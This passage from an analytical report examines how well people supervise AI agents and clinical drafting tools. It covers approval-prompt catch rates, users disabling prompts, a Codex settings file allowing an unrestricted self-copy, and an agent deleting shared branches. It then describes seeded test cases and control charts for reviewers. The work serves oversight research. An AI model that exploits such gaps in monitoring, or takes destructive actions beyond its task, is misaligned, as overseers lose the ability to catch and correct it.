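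At some point in each session, one permission request displayed an obviously dangerous command in place of the real one. The vendor noted whether the tester allowed it. Only the displayed text was different, so approving it did no damage. The testers stopped the command 143 times, a catch rate of 13.6%, with a 95% interval of 11.6% to 15.8%. The other 910 people approved it. (An automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.)

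Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more earlier requests. Habituation would produce this drop, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people. Anthropic doesn't explain how the vendor decided when to show the command. If only some testers reached 50 requests, they may have been quicker to approve things from the start. Anthropic also doesn't say how many people the 5% is based on. If there were 100, the confidence interval would run from about 2% to 11%.

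The early figure may matter more. If testers let 83% of dangerous commands through when they had seen few requests, fatigue during the session can't explain most of the failures. A developer that expected attentive users would have had a launch gap. Some testers may have picked up the habit of approving requests while using other tools. Others may not have understood the command, or may have seen the danger and not cared because the project wasn't theirs.

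Anthropic reports no interviews that would distinguish these explanations, and each needs a different remedy. People who don't understand a command need a clearer description of what it will do. People who stopped reading probably need fewer requests. If people approved because nothing was at stake, the test itself partly caused the error, and the developer needs a more realistic test before drawing conclusions about the product.

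The study's main weakness is its artificial project. Someone who might lose a week of their own work has more reason to read a deletion command than someone paid to complete an exercise. It is also unclear how closely the testers resembled Claude Code's users. Anthropic describes them as "professional testers" in its text but as "paid developers" in a chart caption, which Willison (2026) reproduces in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. FDA would want the manufacturer to settle this before the test, since professional testers and developers could differ in how well they read commands.

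Other features of the study probably made the testers look better than real users. The commands were clearly dangerous, and subtler ones would be harder to catch. The testers also knew they were being evaluated, which tends to make people more careful. The artificial project biases the results in the opposite direction, and this experiment can't show which bias is larger.

Showing each person one dangerous command keeps such commands rare, as they should be in real work, but it yields little information per person. The developer can't tell whether 14% of people are reliably vigilant or everyone has a 14% chance of noticing. Looking for vigilant reviewers and giving them the riskiest work would help a company only in the first case. Showing each person several dangerous commands, spread over several days, would show which is true.

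Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because a low catch rate supported its decision that Claude Code would stop asking most users for permission by default. It announced that decision in the same post as the figures. An outside vendor ran the sessions, which reduces this concern, but Anthropic chose the comparison and reported it. Willison, a software developer who often writes about the security of AI agents, finds the general point about confirmation fatigue convincing and asks for independent confirmation of the post's separate claim about resistance to hidden instructions.

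The catch rates in the three tests of agent supervision differ widely:

| Test | Reviewers | Faults shown to each reviewer | Faults stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yan, approval of every action | 34 people from outside the software industry | 7 in 18 actions | 59.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues, ordinary prompt | 20 volunteers | 6 in 12 actions | 45.0% |
| Anthropic | 1,053 paid testers | 1 in a session | 13.6% |

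The lowest rate comes from the test with the rarest faults, as signal detection theory would predict. But the tests also used different people, tasks and kinds of fault, so rarity may explain only part of the gap. A developer shouldn't use one product's catch rate in another's safety case. The 13.6% is still hard to dismiss, because even if artificial conditions had cut the testers' catch rate to a third of its true value, real users would stop only about 41% of dangerous commands.

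### Clinicians checking drafts

The closest test to the clinic's situation is the experiment by Biro and colleagues, in which physicians submitted 35% to 45% of the faulty AI drafts unedited. Their catch rate was therefore at most 55% to 65%, well short of the clinic's 80%, and it was lower still if any of the drafts they edited kept the fault. With 5% of drafts faulty, a catch rate of 60% would let 2% of replies go out with a fault, twice the clinic's limit.

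These reviewers were physicians, whereas the clinic plans to use nurses who have practised on faulty drafts. That training might close the gap, but the developer would have to show that it does, just as FDA requires new data from a manufacturer that responds to a failed test by offering training. Asking the physicians for their opinions would not have revealed the problem, since most considered the drafts safe.

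Few other studies can help with this question. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found 35 studies on AI-drafted replies, most of which used simulated or anonymised messages. Researchers commonly measured how much clinicians changed a draft and how long the draft was. Neither measure shows whether the clinician caught a fault. A nurse could rewrite the greeting and shorten two sentences but leave a wrong dose in place, and the amount of editing would still suggest a careful review.

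People can catch most serious errors in machine-written text under some conditions. *For the record*, a review of software that drafts notes from recorded consultations, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. Having enough time may be one of those conditions. In a simulation, clinicians needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit an AI-drafted note, while the clinic's plan allows 60 seconds for a reply. Replies are shorter than notes, but probably not by enough to remove the concern that 60 seconds is too short.

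According to the same review, omissions may be particularly hard to find because the reader has to recognise that something is absent. A developer that plants only wrong numbers and names will therefore probably overestimate how well its reviewers catch errors, so the clinic's test should include omissions too. One faulty draft might give the right dose but leave out the blood test the patient needs, and another might answer a question about a refill but ignore the chest pain mentioned in the patient's last sentence.

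*LLM-Generated Lay-Language Protocols for Molecular Tumor Board Patients*, a study of AI-drafted letters to cancer patients, describes a workflow that depends on expert reviewers catching every critical error before a letter goes out. The study notes that reviewers do worse under real work pressure. If a developer tests clinicians without a time limit, the results may therefore greatly overstate how well they will catch errors when they are busy.

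### What a short test can't show

A nurse in the clinic will review about 15,000 drafts in six months. A two-hour test covers 120 of them, less than 1%. Anthropic's testers seemed to become less careful over a single session, but the experiment doesn't show whether the decline continues for weeks, levels off or reverses after a night's sleep. Repeating the session on five days would show whether reviewers recover overnight, but not how they would be affected by a year without practice or by several months in which the system was never seriously wrong.

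FDA permits testing under conditions of actual use when a simulation isn't good enough. Its examples include home dialysis machines, for which results from a conference room might not apply in a home. Simulated testing should come first. An AI developer could follow this approach by releasing its product to two or three clinics for a few months, with a doctor rechecking every reply after the nurses and before it reaches a patient. This would protect patients while the developer measured what the nurses missed. But nurses who knew about the doctor might check less carefully, and FDA warns that participants in clinical studies usually have different training and closer supervision than ordinary users.

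The developer also tests the product with the settings it chose, but deployers and users can change them. In 80 of the 290 reports in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, automatic approval had played a part. Some users turn it on to avoid hundreds of requests in a session. Tests of how well people respond to an approval screen don't apply to users who have turned the screen off.

Some of these changes are predictable enough to test. The developer can list what its product allows a customer to do and test the weakest permitted arrangement alongside the recommended one. For the clinic, one group of nurses could review 120 drafts in two hours while another reviews the same drafts in one hour. If the second group caught only half the faults, the developer could cap the number of drafts the software releases per hour. The developer should separately test the managers who control these settings,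 giving them a growing backlog and a bulk-approval switch.

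## What usage logs show about real supervision

Usage logs record some of what people do with a product over months, with no observer present, whereas a test before release lasts hours or days. Most of the published figures come from coding agents, where one program shows the approval request, takes the user's answer and records both.

### The permission prompt

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that Claude Code originally asked users by default before running a command or changing a file. In August 2026, Anthropic made automated approval the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans, though users can still choose the prompts. The company's approval figures predate this change. With prompts on, the agent reads and searches files without asking. When it does ask, the user can allow the action, refuse it, or allow it and skip future prompts for similar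 commands. Users can also write allow-rules, which are lines in a settings file that approve every command of a certain form, or turn the prompts off.

An approval prompt relies on the user to understand what a command will do. In an example Anthropic adapted from its internal incident log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (branches are parallel versions of a project's code). The agent listed the branches on the shared server and issued a command to delete some of them. To stop this at an approval prompt, the user would have to read the command, see that it affected the shared server, realise that they had meant only the copies on their own machine, and be willing to hold up the work. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that most approval prompts in commercial products show only the raw command on a single line, so users have to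 work out its effects from their own knowledge.

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, requests approval less often because it works in a sandbox, a closed-off area where it can edit the project and run local commands freely. It needs approval only to reach outside the sandbox. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions at OpenAI, of which 720 would have interrupted a user. Anthropic reports that Claude Code showed 84% fewer approval prompts when sandboxed actions were approved automatically. A drop in approvals after a change like that reflects the product's design and shouldn't be counted as drift.

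### What each trace can show

| Trace | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Approvals and rejections | How often users refuse, and which requests | Whether anyone read the approved requests, or whether they were safe |
| Time per decision | Approvals too fast for anyone to have read the request | Whether a slow decision was careful, since the user may have been away |
| Edits to the output | That the user changed something before accepting it | Whether the change fixed a fault |
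| Interruptions | That somebody was paying attention at that moment | Whether anybody was paying attention the rest of the time |
| Permission settings | Which actions no longer need approval | Whether the user checks the results in another way |
| Hours run without a person | How much work the agent does between instructions | Whether the user was watching, and how risky the work was |

Edits are hard to interpret even in detailed logs. For *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to publish their logs. About 59% of agent-written code ended up in the developers' saved work, compared with 65% in sessions where the agent wrote more than 99% of the saved code. The researchers point out that the agent's output may have suited these users better, or the users may have looked less closely. A security scanner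 found about 3.2 times as many new vulnerabilities per line in these sessions as in ones where people and agents shared the writing. This is consistent with weaker scrutiny, but the two groups of sessions probably involved different kinds of work.

Running time is informative about supervision mainly at the extremes. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) adds up how long Codex was active for each user. At OpenAI, the median employee had it running for 2.5 hours on 11 June 2026 and could have watched all of it. Employees at the 99th percentile reached about 71 hours a day because several agents ran at once. Somebody who watched one agent at a time for 16 hours would see less than a quarter of that. The measure also includes pauses of up to 30 minutes, so it can count an agent that is waiting for the user as running.

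Running several agents divides a user's attention, which a log of approvals doesn't show. About two-thirds of Codex users outside OpenAI never had two agents working at once during the week studied, but the practice is more common among heavy users. Cursor, which makes a rival coding tool, reports that 86.6% of its most engaged group started a chat while another agent was running, compared with 25.2% of users between the median and the top tenth.

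### Approval rates

In early 2026, Anthropic reported that users accepted 93% of permission prompts. By August, it put the figure at 97%, which means the share of rejected prompts had fallen from 7% to 3%. Between the two reports, some users moved to automated approval or wrote more allow-rules, so the prompts they would have seen were no longer counted. The models had also changed. The drop in rejections therefore does not by itself show that users were paying less attention.

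Even a very high approval rate isn't proof of carelessness. If users reject a share *r* of requests, and a share *f* should have been rejected, their catch rate can be no higher than

*r* / *f*.

With 3% of requests rejected, users could be catching every bad request if 3% were bad. If 6% were bad, they would be catching at most half of them, and less than half if some of the rejected requests were harmless.

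Automated reviewers in rival products give a rough estimate of *f*. OpenAI's reviewer refused 7 of the 720 requests in the snapshot, or about 1%. Cursor's blocks around 4% of the actions it reviews, according to Gomes and McPeak in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*. An attentive person who agreed with either reviewer would approve between 96% and 99% of requests, so the 97% approval rate alone is almost no evidence of whether people are paying attention. The comparison is loose, since these reviewers make mistakes and see a different mix of actions. Anthropic's experiment is better evidence of inattention, because testers stopped only 13.6% of dangerous commands.

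Anthropic also compares permission requests with the plans Claude Code can present before starting work. Users reject 39% of plans and 3% of individual permission requests, so they don't click "yes" to everything. But they would probably reject plans more often than permission requests even if they read both with equal care, because a plan contains far more to disagree with than a request to list some files, and rejecting a plan is often just a way of asking for a better one.

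Users' accounts suggest that many do not read permission requests carefully. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, a third said they skimmed, and a fifth said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee said, "There's no way that I can actually go through all the permission requests." The researchers warn developers not to treat repeated approvals as a stable preference, because the approvals may reflect fatigue.

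Decision times would help here, but Anthropic's August post gives none. Very short times for commands that need reading would be strong evidence that users approve out of habit. Asking users to give a reason for each approval would probably help less. Hospitals' barcode systems prompted staff for reasons, but staff gave no cause for the failed scan in most of the drug overrides that Koppel and colleagues examined.

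### Permission settings

Settings are often more revealing than clicks, because a single choice can remove thousands of later decisions. According to Anthropic, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written at least one allow-rule for shell commands by June 2026, and the share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. (Shell commands are typed instructions that can do almost anything on a computer.)

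Some of these rules are narrow, such as one that allows a tool for tidying code. Others allow any shell command, or any program written in a language such as Python, which in practice is nearly the same permission. Anthropic gives 5% for the first kind of broad rule and 43% for the second, but doesn't make clear whether these are shares of all active users or only of those with rules. About 48% of active users had given up most of the protection the prompts offer if the shares are of all users, or about 24% if they are only of users with rules.

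Sixty-two percent of users had also bypassed prompts, either by using the mode that turns them all off or by clicking "don't ask again" for shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions began with all prompts off. Even careful users can't review commands that run without a prompt. If users catch 80% of the dangerous commands they see, but a quarter of dangerous commands never produce a prompt, they stop only 60% of the total.

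Trębacz and colleagues found similar behaviour at OpenAI, where a "sizable minority" of internal Codex users allowed every command beginning with the word "python". One settings file permanently allowed Codex to start another copy of itself with the restrictions off.

Outsiders can study some of this too. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) points out that some public code repositories include the agent's settings file, so researchers can compare projects that grant a lot of autonomy with projects that supervise more closely. But the settings don't show how much harm the agent could do. A developer who has turned off every permission prompt may be working in a sandbox that contains nothing valuable. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 82.2% of respondents said they were more willing to grant permission in a controlled environment.

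### Anthropic's study of agent autonomy

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) is the largest published analysis of how supervision changes with experience. It draws on millions of interactions from Claude Code and Anthropic's public API. Claude Code provided whole sessions, which Anthropic could link to a user's earlier ones. The API, which other companies use to build products on Anthropic's models, provided only individual tool calls, such as running a program or sending a message. Claude classified much of the material because privacy limits kept the researchers from inspecting it.

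The main results on supervision were these:

- **Automatic approval.** Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run with full automatic approval about 20% of the time. By 750 sessions, this was over 40%.
- **Interruptions.** Users with about 10 sessions interrupted the agent in 5% of turns, a turn being the work it does after one instruction. More experienced users did so in around 9%.
- **Interventions by staff.** Among Anthropic's own employees, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025. Over the same period, the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.
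- **Human involvement through the API.** A person was involved in some way in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on highly complex ones.

The staff figure can fall while the users' figure rises, because the staff figure is interventions per session over time, while the users' figure compares turns by people with different amounts of experience. A better model needs less correcting, so staff may have intervened less without watching any less.

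The API percentages are upper bounds on actual supervision. Anthropic checked Claude's classifications and found that Claude was nearly always right when it classified an action as having no human involvement, but sometimes identified involvement where there was none. An action can also count as having human involvement even if nobody reviewed it. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical as tasks get longer, and that complex tasks may come more often from experienced users.

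Anthropic describes the rise in automatic approval as trust building gradually, but acknowledges that the product's defaults may explain part of it. At the time of the study, everyone started with manual approval, so some of the increase may have come from people finding the setting they would have wanted from the beginning, which would make that part a launch gap rather than drift.

Users who reach 750 sessions may also differ from other users. The analysis covered accounts opened after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published it on 18 February 2026, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by then had averaged about five a day. Suppose 20% of new users approved everything automatically, the rest never did, and nobody changed. The share approving automatically would still rise to 40% at 750 sessions if those users were 2.7 times as likely as the rest to get that far. The steady growth in allow-rules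 means some users probably did change, but the rise of 20 percentage points isn't a reliable measure of how much a typical user changes.

The study covers one company's models over a few months, and Claude Code is used overwhelmingly for software, where people can run the code to see whether it works. Anthropic expects the shift to be slower, or to look different, in fields where checking an answer takes as much expertise as producing it. The clinic's nurses work in such a field.

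### Eroded attention or a better method

Anthropic has published two interpretations of its users' behaviour. In February, it attributed the figures to a change of strategy, with new users approving each action beforehand and experienced users letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong. In August, it suggested that many users were approving prompts reflexively. Both can be true, because the August figure covers people who still see prompts, while the February explanation is mostly about people who have turned them off. Both interpretations also support having fewer prompts, which is in Anthropic's commercial interest because it sells an agent for long unattended work.

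Some independent evidence suggests that users have moved their attention elsewhere. In the sessions that Baumann and colleagues collected, users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns but pushed back with a correction, a rejection or a report of failure in 45.7%, so a count of interruptions alone would miss most of the pushback. Users also seem to concentrate on deciding what the agent should do. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), an analysis of about 400,000 sessions, estimated that users made 70% of the planning decisions but only 20% of the decisions about how to carry out the plan. That would also help explain why they reject so many plans.

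The rise in interruptions is weaker evidence than it looks. The Decoder, in *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, wrote of the same study that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". Longer turns also give users more chances to interrupt. In the June analysis, each prompt set off about 5 actions when the user seemed to be a novice at the task and about 12 when the user seemed to be an expert. If new and experienced users of Claude Code differed by the same amount, new users, who interrupted 5% of turns, would interrupt once per 100 actions, and experienced users, who interrupted 9%, would interrupt once per 133. Experienced users would then be interrupting less often per action. This is only an illustration, because knowing a subject well is different from having used the tool for a long time.

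When people interrupt an agent, they are mostly steering it toward the result they want. The most common reason in Anthropic's February study was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). In the survey of 203 developers in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, 65% said they intervened because the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, and only 34% because it was about to run a risky or destructive command. A developer that relies on users to stop dangerous commands can't assume that steering will stop them. An interruption can rescue an hour-long task that has gone off course, but it usually comes too late to prevent a deletion that takes a second. Irreversible actions may be rare (Anthropic estimated that they made up only 0.8% of tool calls through its API), but they are where approval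 beforehand matters most.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* found no sign that developers who gave agents more autonomy did more of some other kind of checking instead. These developers also tended to approve actions without close review, in 48 of 77 comparisons between a type of work and a type of action. They were no more likely to use any of the safeguards in the survey. Developers working on safety-critical systems reported approving without close review more often than other developers for six of the seven types of action. These are self-reports from volunteers at a single time, so they can't show how anybody changed, but they count against the more optimistic interpretation that users who grant more autonomy have found a better way to supervise.

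Users may instead have moved their checking to the end. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 52.3% of respondents said they check the result after the agent finishes. Amplifying's *Coding Agents* followed 230 agent-written pull requests (proposed changes to a shared project) accepted in May and June 2026. GitHub recorded no human reviewer for 44.3% of them. The sample is small, and the developer who submitted a change may have read it without GitHub recording that. A person who reads only the code would also miss any harmful actions the agent took while writing it.

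On balance, the case that people pay little attention to prompts is stronger than the case that something equally protective has replaced them. Makers of coding agents could settle more of the dispute with records they already hold or could collect:

| Data | If attention has eroded | If users supervise in a better way |
|---|---|---|
| Decision times and refusals, by how dangerous the command is | A deletion gets the same quick approval as a file listing | Users take longer over dangerous commands and refuse more of them |
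| Interruptions per 100 actions of similar risk, for the same users over time | They fall | They stay level or rise |
| Harmful actions under automatic approval | Users notice late or never | Users usually step in before lasting damage |
| How often users open changed files and action logs | Less often as they gain experience | More often once they stop approving each step |
| Unintended harm per 1,000 actions on similar tasks | It rises after a user turns on automatic approval | It stays level or falls |

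The last row is the most important for safety and the hardest to measure fairly. Anthropic already grades some sessions for the severity of unintended harm, but it selects them from those its safety systems have flagged, so they aren't typical. Users also choose when to turn on automatic approval, so it will look safer than it is if they use it mainly for harmless projects, and more dangerous than it is if they use it for their most ambitious work. A maker could reduce this problem by recommending the setting to a random half of new users and comparing harm between the two halves, including everyone who ignored the recommendation.

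## Measuring whether reviewers still catch errors

An approval rate depends both on how good the AI's work is and on how carefully people check it. Let *b* be the share of items that are faulty and *d* the catch rate, and let *f* now stand for the share of sound items that reviewers wrongly reject. The approval rate is then

1 − [*b* × *d* + (1 − *b*) × *f*].

Suppose the clinic's nurses never reject a sound draft, so *f* is zero, and their approval rate rises from 95% to 99%. At the start, 5% of drafts were faulty and the nurses caught them all. The model may have improved, so that only 1% of drafts are faulty and the nurses still catch every one. Or 5% may still be faulty and the nurses now catch only one in five, so that 40 faulty replies go out for every 1,000 drafts. The log shows 10 rejections per 1,000 drafts in both cases.

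The approval rate is even less informative when nurses also reject sound drafts. A nurse who rejected 4% of drafts at random would catch only 4% of faults but would have an approval rate of 96%, the same rate the clinic would expect from nurses who catch 80% of faults. If the clinic set a target for the approval rate, nurses could meet it without reading the drafts.

Estimating *d* requires someone other than the reviewer to know which items are faulty. The clinic can plant faulty drafts in the nurses' queue, or have someone else recheck a random sample of the drafts the nurses approved.

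### How airports test baggage screeners

The idea of planting test items in live work is older than airport security. Schwaninger and Wales, in *One year later*, trace it to a 1964 discussion by Broadbent of people who monitor radar or inspect factory goods. Airports now have the best-developed version, threat image projection (TIP), which shows baggage screeners X-ray images of weapons that aren't there. The European Union's rules, which Eurlexa (2024) reproduces, and common practice at airports make it work roughly like this:

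1. The software projects a stored image of a bomb, gun or knife onto the X-ray of a passenger's bag, in a position that varies. Some systems instead show a complete stored image of a bag with a weapon inside. In that case the screener must not be able to see the real bags going in, and should not meet the same image again within 12 months.
2. Nothing tells the screener that a test is coming.
3. A screener who suspects a weapon presses a button.
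4. A message then says whether the screener found a projected weapon, missed one, or raised an alarm when the software had projected nothing.
5. After finding a projected weapon, the screener inspects the bag's image again without it, because the bag could also contain a real one. If the software had projected nothing, staff search the bag.
6. The software stores each screener's results for at least 12 months.

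The best evidence that threat image projection (TIP) scores reflect how well screeners detect real threats comes from *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, by Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues. They analysed about 1.2 million tests of 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. The software there added a weapon to 2.9% of bag images, within the usual range of 1% to 4%. Screeners' TIP scores predicted how well they did in nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint.

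Buser and colleagues cite a less encouraging 2017 study, which found a correlation of 0.31 between the two kinds of test in one dataset and none in another. Their own result is stronger because of the size of its sample, although two of the team also work at CASRA, a Swiss centre that has built a tool for analysing TIP data, according to CASRA's *Science & Security* (2018), and so have some interest in the scores being useful. Their data also come from only one airport, and the software recorded only hits and misses, so a screener who raised the alarm on every bag would have scored 100%.

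Screeners can sometimes recognise a test. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 screeners rated 600 TIP images. They judged that 34% had a visible flaw, such as a weapon passing through the heel of a shoe, or an unrealistic scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The figure was 65% for weapons projected onto loose items in a tray and 8% for weapons projected onto closed bags. If screeners learn to look for these flaws, their scores will rise even if they get no better at finding real weapons.

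Testing can fail when the tests are turned off or their results aren't collected, and both happened in US airport screening. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) tests screeners with Threat Image Projection (TIP), which inserts fake threats into X-ray images. In 2016 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined these tests. GAO's *Aviation Security* found that nearly 14% of airports had submitted no TIP results in 2013. At some airports, staff had turned TIP off for long periods because the software didn't work with new X-ray machines. TSA had no process for checking whether all airports were sending their results. GAO reports that TSA later issued new procedures for collecting them.

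The same audit covers covert tests that TSA's local staff ran with volunteers carrying prohibited items. When an outside contractor repeated these tests at 40 airports, screeners did worse than they had in the local tests. Officials suspected that the local tests had not stayed secret, since small airports had trouble finding volunteers the screeners wouldn't recognise. A clinic should expect the same problem if the senior nurse who plants the drafts shares a desk with the people she is testing.

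### Planting faulty drafts

The clinic could make 2% of each nurse's drafts seeded test cases, or about 2.4 per shift of 120 drafts and 12 a week. The software would alter a real draft, show it to the nurse, and record the nurse's decision. It would then reveal the alteration and show the original draft for the nurse to review as usual.

A missed test case is more dangerous here than at an airport. The projected gun doesn't exist, so nobody gets hurt if the screener overlooks it, but an altered dose is text that software could send to a patient. The system that sends replies should block any reply with a test marker, even if the nurse has approved it, and any reply whose marker it can't read. Somebody should try to get past this block before the first test. The altered text also has to stay out of the patient's record, where another clinician might act on it. With coding agents, the developer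 can change only what the screen displays, as Anthropic did in its experiment, so that approving the fake command does nothing.

Test cases measure the catch rate only for the kinds of error they contain. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI systems. The best system found 71 errors, and all of them together found 93. In the seven that every system missed, Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. Litvak does not know how closely the planted errors resemble those in real papers. The clinic would face the same uncertainty if it wrote all its test cases itself.

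The clinic already has a source of more realistic faults. Under the plan, a doctor checks 200 drafts a month before any nurse sees them and finds about ten faulty ones. The clinic could leave those ten in the nurses' queue, with the same block on sending. They would include faults nobody would have thought to invent, but not any the doctor missed.

The collection also needs upkeep. At the airport that Buser and colleagues studied, staff replaced at least 10% of the images each year. TSA considers removing images that nearly everyone detects, and it checks whether often-missed ones are unrealistically hard. The clinic could do the same and, like Riz à Porta and colleagues, occasionally ask nurses to judge which drafts look artificial.

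A simple test needs surprisingly few cases. Suppose the clinic wants to know whether the catch rate has fallen from 80% to 60%. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants about an 80% chance of noticing a real fall. The standard formula gives

*n* = [(1.645 × √(0.8 × 0.2) + 0.842 × √(0.6 × 0.4)) / (0.8 − 0.6)]² ≈ 29.

The clinic would plant 29 faulty drafts and conclude that the catch rate had fallen if the nurses missed ten or more. One nurse would see 29 planted drafts in about two and a half weeks. Detecting a smaller fall, such as from 80% to 70%, would take about four times as many.

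### Seeding changes the catch rate it measures

Planting faults makes faults less rare, which raises the catch rate. For the diligent reviewer in the earlier signal detection example, if 2% of the queue were test cases, the catch rate would rise from about 75% to 80% when 5% of the AI's outputs are faulty, and from 44% to about 66% when only 1% are. Planting faults therefore protects patients as well as measuring supervision, and it helps most when the model makes few errors. But the measured rate applies only while the planting continues, so a clinic that tested its nurses for one month a year would overestimate their catch rate in the other eleven.

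The benefit may also be narrow. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, asked students to search screens of similar-looking letters for a T or an O, each of which appeared in 10% of ordinary trials. The researchers then mixed in 50 extra trials that always contained a target and told students afterwards where it was. When every extra target was the same letter, students became better at finding that letter in the ordinary trials but no better at finding the other. Eye tracking in a later experiment suggested that the extra trials drew people's gaze towards shapes like the planted target without making them look at more of the screen.

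Undergraduates searching for letters differ greatly from nurses reading prescriptions, and the researchers planted far more targets than an airport or clinic would. But if the same effect occurs with text, a clinic that planted only wrong doses would train its nurses to look for wrong doses. Their measured catch rate would improve while they kept missing other problems, such as a patient's chest pain. This is another reason to vary the planted faults and report the catch rate for each type separately.

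Feedback probably has value beyond its effect on rare faults. Gaube and colleagues list feedback on past outcomes among the factors that help overseers interpret what they see. A nurse who misses a fault normally doesn't hear about it, so a test case may be their only chance to learn what a dangerous draft looks like.

### Rechecking what reviewers approved

Alternatively, a second person can review a random sample of approved drafts without knowing who approved them. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes a similar check for companies that use AI in their own research. They would track defects in randomly selected AI outputs, along with whether and how people had reviewed each output, how serious the defects were and how long they took to surface.

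Second review uses the AI's real faults, and the first reviewer can't recognise a test because nobody has changed the draft. But it takes a lot of staff time to find each missed fault, because most of the drafts nurses approve are sound. Suppose 50 of 1,000 drafts are faulty, and nurses catch and reject 80% of those, or 40. They approve the other 960, of which 10 are faulty. If the clinic rechecks a random 100 of the approved drafts, the sample will contain about one missed fault on average, and there is about a one-in-three chance that it contains none.

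If the catch rate fell to 60%, the share of approved drafts with a fault would rise from about 1.0% to 2.1%. Detecting that change as reliably as the 29-case test would take about 790 rechecked drafts. At a minute each, this is 13 hours of a doctor's time. The same rise could also mean that the model had got worse. To separate the two, the clinic has to count the faults that nurses caught, by confirming that the drafts they rejected were faulty, and then calculate

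*d* = faults caught / (faults caught + estimated faults missed).

The second reviewer makes mistakes too. In *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (2026), three experts judged the same 280 pieces of AI-assisted social science without knowing how each had been produced. Their agreement averaged 0.67, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. A doctor who rechecks drafts may overlook the same subtle faults as the nurses. Suppose 1,000 drafts contain 50 faults and the nurses catch 40. If the doctor would notice only three of the 10 they missed, the nurses' estimated catch rate is 40 out of 43, or 93%, when the true rate is 80%.

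False alarms cause the opposite error. If the doctor wrongly faults just 1% of sound drafts, the number of apparent misses roughly doubles, and the estimated catch rate drops to about 67%. So another person should confirm each fault the doctor reports. *To Err Is Human* (2025) describes such a check on an AI tool that looks for mistakes in published papers. Researchers checked by hand everything the tool had reported in 60 randomly chosen papers, to see how many of the mistakes were real. They also planted 90 mistakes in another 15 papers to learn how many the tool missed.

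| | Seeded test cases | Second review |
|---|---|---|
| Items needed to detect a fall from 80% to 60% | 29, plus the work of preparing them | About 790 approved drafts, plus a check of the rejected ones |
| Faults covered | Those that somebody chose to plant | Those the AI really produces |
| Why the estimate may be too high | Nurses recognise the tests, or become more alert because of them | The second reviewer misses the same faults |
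| Why it may be too low | The planted faults are unusually hard | The second reviewer faults sound drafts |
| Danger to patients | A test case gets past the block | A real faulty reply has already gone out, unless the clinic holds the sample back |

Seeding gives the clinic regular results, so it can detect changes in the catch rate, while a larger second review once or twice a year shows whether the planted faults resemble real ones. Airports combine TIP with covert tests for similar reasons. If the seeded catch rate is 85% and the second review suggests 60%, the clinic should find out why they differ before trusting either figure.

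Litvak and *To Err Is Human* applied these methods to AI reviewers, which are easier to test this way because they don't get anxious or compare notes. Hossain and colleagues, Yan and Anthropic planted faults for people to find, but in research sessions, so their experiments don't show how the share of planted faults that reviewers catch would change over months of ordinary work.

### Control charts and cumulative sums

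Once the clinic has weekly results, it has to decide which dips matter. A control chart plots each week's catch rate with limits that ordinary chance should rarely cross, usually three standard deviations either side of the expected value. For *n* test cases and an expected catch rate of 80%, the lower limit is

0.8 − 3 × √(0.8 × 0.2 / *n*).

With 12 cases a week, the limit is 45%, so a nurse would have to catch five or fewer to fall below it. A nurse whose catch rate had dropped to 60% would do so in only about 16% of weeks, so detecting the decline would take six weeks on average. Pooling four nurses' results raises the weekly chance of detection to about 70% if all four have declined equally, but it can hide a decline in just one.

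A control chart of this kind is slow because it judges every week separately. Three poor weeks in a row are suspicious even if none is bad enough to cross the limit. A cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, keeps a running total instead. To detect a fall from 80% to 60%, each result changes the total according to how much likelier it would be at the lower catch rate:

- A miss is twice as likely (40% instead of 20%), so it adds ln 2, or 0.693.
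- A catch is three-quarters as likely (60% instead of 80%), so it subtracts 0.288.
- The total never goes below zero. Otherwise a nurse could build up credit over months of good results, and it would take a long run of misses to use it up.
- The clinic investigates when the total reaches a threshold.

Here is a short sequence with a threshold of 3:

| Case | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
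|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result | Catch | Miss | Catch | Catch | Miss | Miss | Catch | Miss | Miss | Catch | Miss |
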